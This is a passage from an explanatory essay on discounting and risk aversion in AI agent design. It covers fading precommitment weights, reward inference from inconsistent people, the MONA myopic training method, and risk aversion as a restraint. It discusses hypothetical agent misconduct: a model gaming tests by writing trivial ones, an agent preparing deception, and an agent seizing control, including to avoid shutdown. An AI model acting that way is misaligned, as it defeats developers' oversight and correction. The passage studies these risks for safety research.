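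The result is a precommitted agent. Pitis acknowledges that the principals' preferences at the first step then decide everything the agent does, even for people whose preferences have since changed or who weren't there at the start. He suggests letting the influence of the original weights fade, at a rate set by a number η between 0 and 1. In his example, the person's taste shifts over the first ten steps from playing every day to playing once in every ten. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standard. With η = 0, it plays for five steps before adopting the new pattern, which is worth 2.64. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.11. The first day's self gives up about 3 per cent of its value, and later selves get what they want. This makes the agent slightly inconsistent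 by design, which seems reasonable when the people it serves really do change their minds.

### Inferring what an inconsistent person wants

Both methods assume that the designer knows the principals' rewards and discount factors. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer rewards from behaviour. The observer assumes a rule for how people choose, such as taking an action more often the more they value it, and then looks for a reward function that would produce the observed choices. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observed person doesn't discount exponentially, the behaviour may leave the reward too uncertain to work out what an exponential discounter with the same tastes should do, however much data the observer collects from the same environment.

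For example, a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 gives tomorrow's reward half the weight of today's. An observer sees this person choose an activity over staying at home, which has a reward of 0, but doesn't know what reward the activity brings today or tomorrow.

| Reward today / tomorrow | Value to the person | Value to an assistant with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 / 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 / −4 | 1 | −0.6 |

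The activity might be exercise, which is unpleasant today and beneficial tomorrow, or a party, which is fun today and causes a hangover tomorrow. The person values both at 1 and would choose either equally often. Even though the observer knows exactly how the person discounts, an assistant that used the inferred reward but discounted at 0.9 per day would recommend the activity in one case and advise against it in the other.

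In nearly any task that is sure to end, the problem arises whenever the assistant weighs the next step differently from the person. Matching the person's weight on the next step doesn't fully solve it, because for any person who doesn't discount exponentially, there are longer tasks in which every exponential assistant could go wrong. Copying the person's whole discount function avoids the mismatch, but a re-anchored assistant would then copy the preference reversals too. Behaviour alone is therefore least useful to the designers who most want to correct for human inconsistency. The theorems cover a single environment, so watching the same person in varied settings may narrow down the possibilities, and an assistant can also ask whether the person enjoyed the activity.

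### Short-sightedness and caution as safety measures

Most designers accept a short horizon only because of noise or limited computing power. Some safety researchers want one as a safeguard, because an agent that optimizes only for the near future has no reason to prepare a deception that would benefit it only much later. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a training method, called MONA. An overseer judges whether each action looks like a good part of a longer plan, and the agent is trained on that approval and the immediate reward, but not on what its actions lead to at later steps.

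In one MONA test case, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself. Ordinary training rewards the model for writing trivial tests, because they raise its score at the next step. MONA removes this incentive by setting the discount factor γ to zero from one step to the next, so the program's score doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests. This is still exponential discounting, so the agent can't be led into endless delay, unlike the agent that looks two steps ahead.

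The main objection is that the overseer has to supply the foresight. If the overseer can't recognise a good first move, the agent won't learn to make it, however useful it would be. If the overseer bases approval on later results, the agent again has a reason to influence them. The agent also ignores later damage, so the overseer has to notice that too. The AppWorld results suggest that the loss of performance could be large. Even a mild discount of 0.95 per turn lowered the bigger models' scores by 10 points or more, though those agents had no overseer to make up for it.

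Risk aversion could restrain an agent in a different way. Suppose an agent can either cooperate with its developers for a sure reward of 1 or try to seize control, with a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 1,000 and nothing if it fails. A risk-neutral agent values the attempt at 100 and makes it. An agent that uses the entropic measure with β = 1 values it at 0.11 and cooperates. The size of the prize hardly matters to this agent, and it would make the attempt only if the chance of success were above 63 per cent.

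This protection is most needed against capable agents, but it weakens as an agent's chance of successfully seizing control rises. It also depends on cooperation being the safe option. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that its developers will shut it down before it collects its reward, cooperation is worth only 0.38 to it, and a 32 per cent chance of success is enough to make seizing control more attractive. A cautious agent might even seek control to guard against being shut down. Developers who rely on its caution would therefore have to make the reward for cooperating dependable, for instance by keeping their promises to it.

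The agent's caution also has to last. Its aversion to distant risks fades if the designer applies the entropic measure to a discounted total. If the designer instead applies the measure step by step, the agent may turn down many gambles that its developers would want it to take. The designer also has to instil the right attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained a language model to a chosen degree of risk aversion, but they measured it with hypothetical investments. Nobody knows whether such training would carry over to a decision about seizing control, and offering a capable agent the real choice would not be a safe test.
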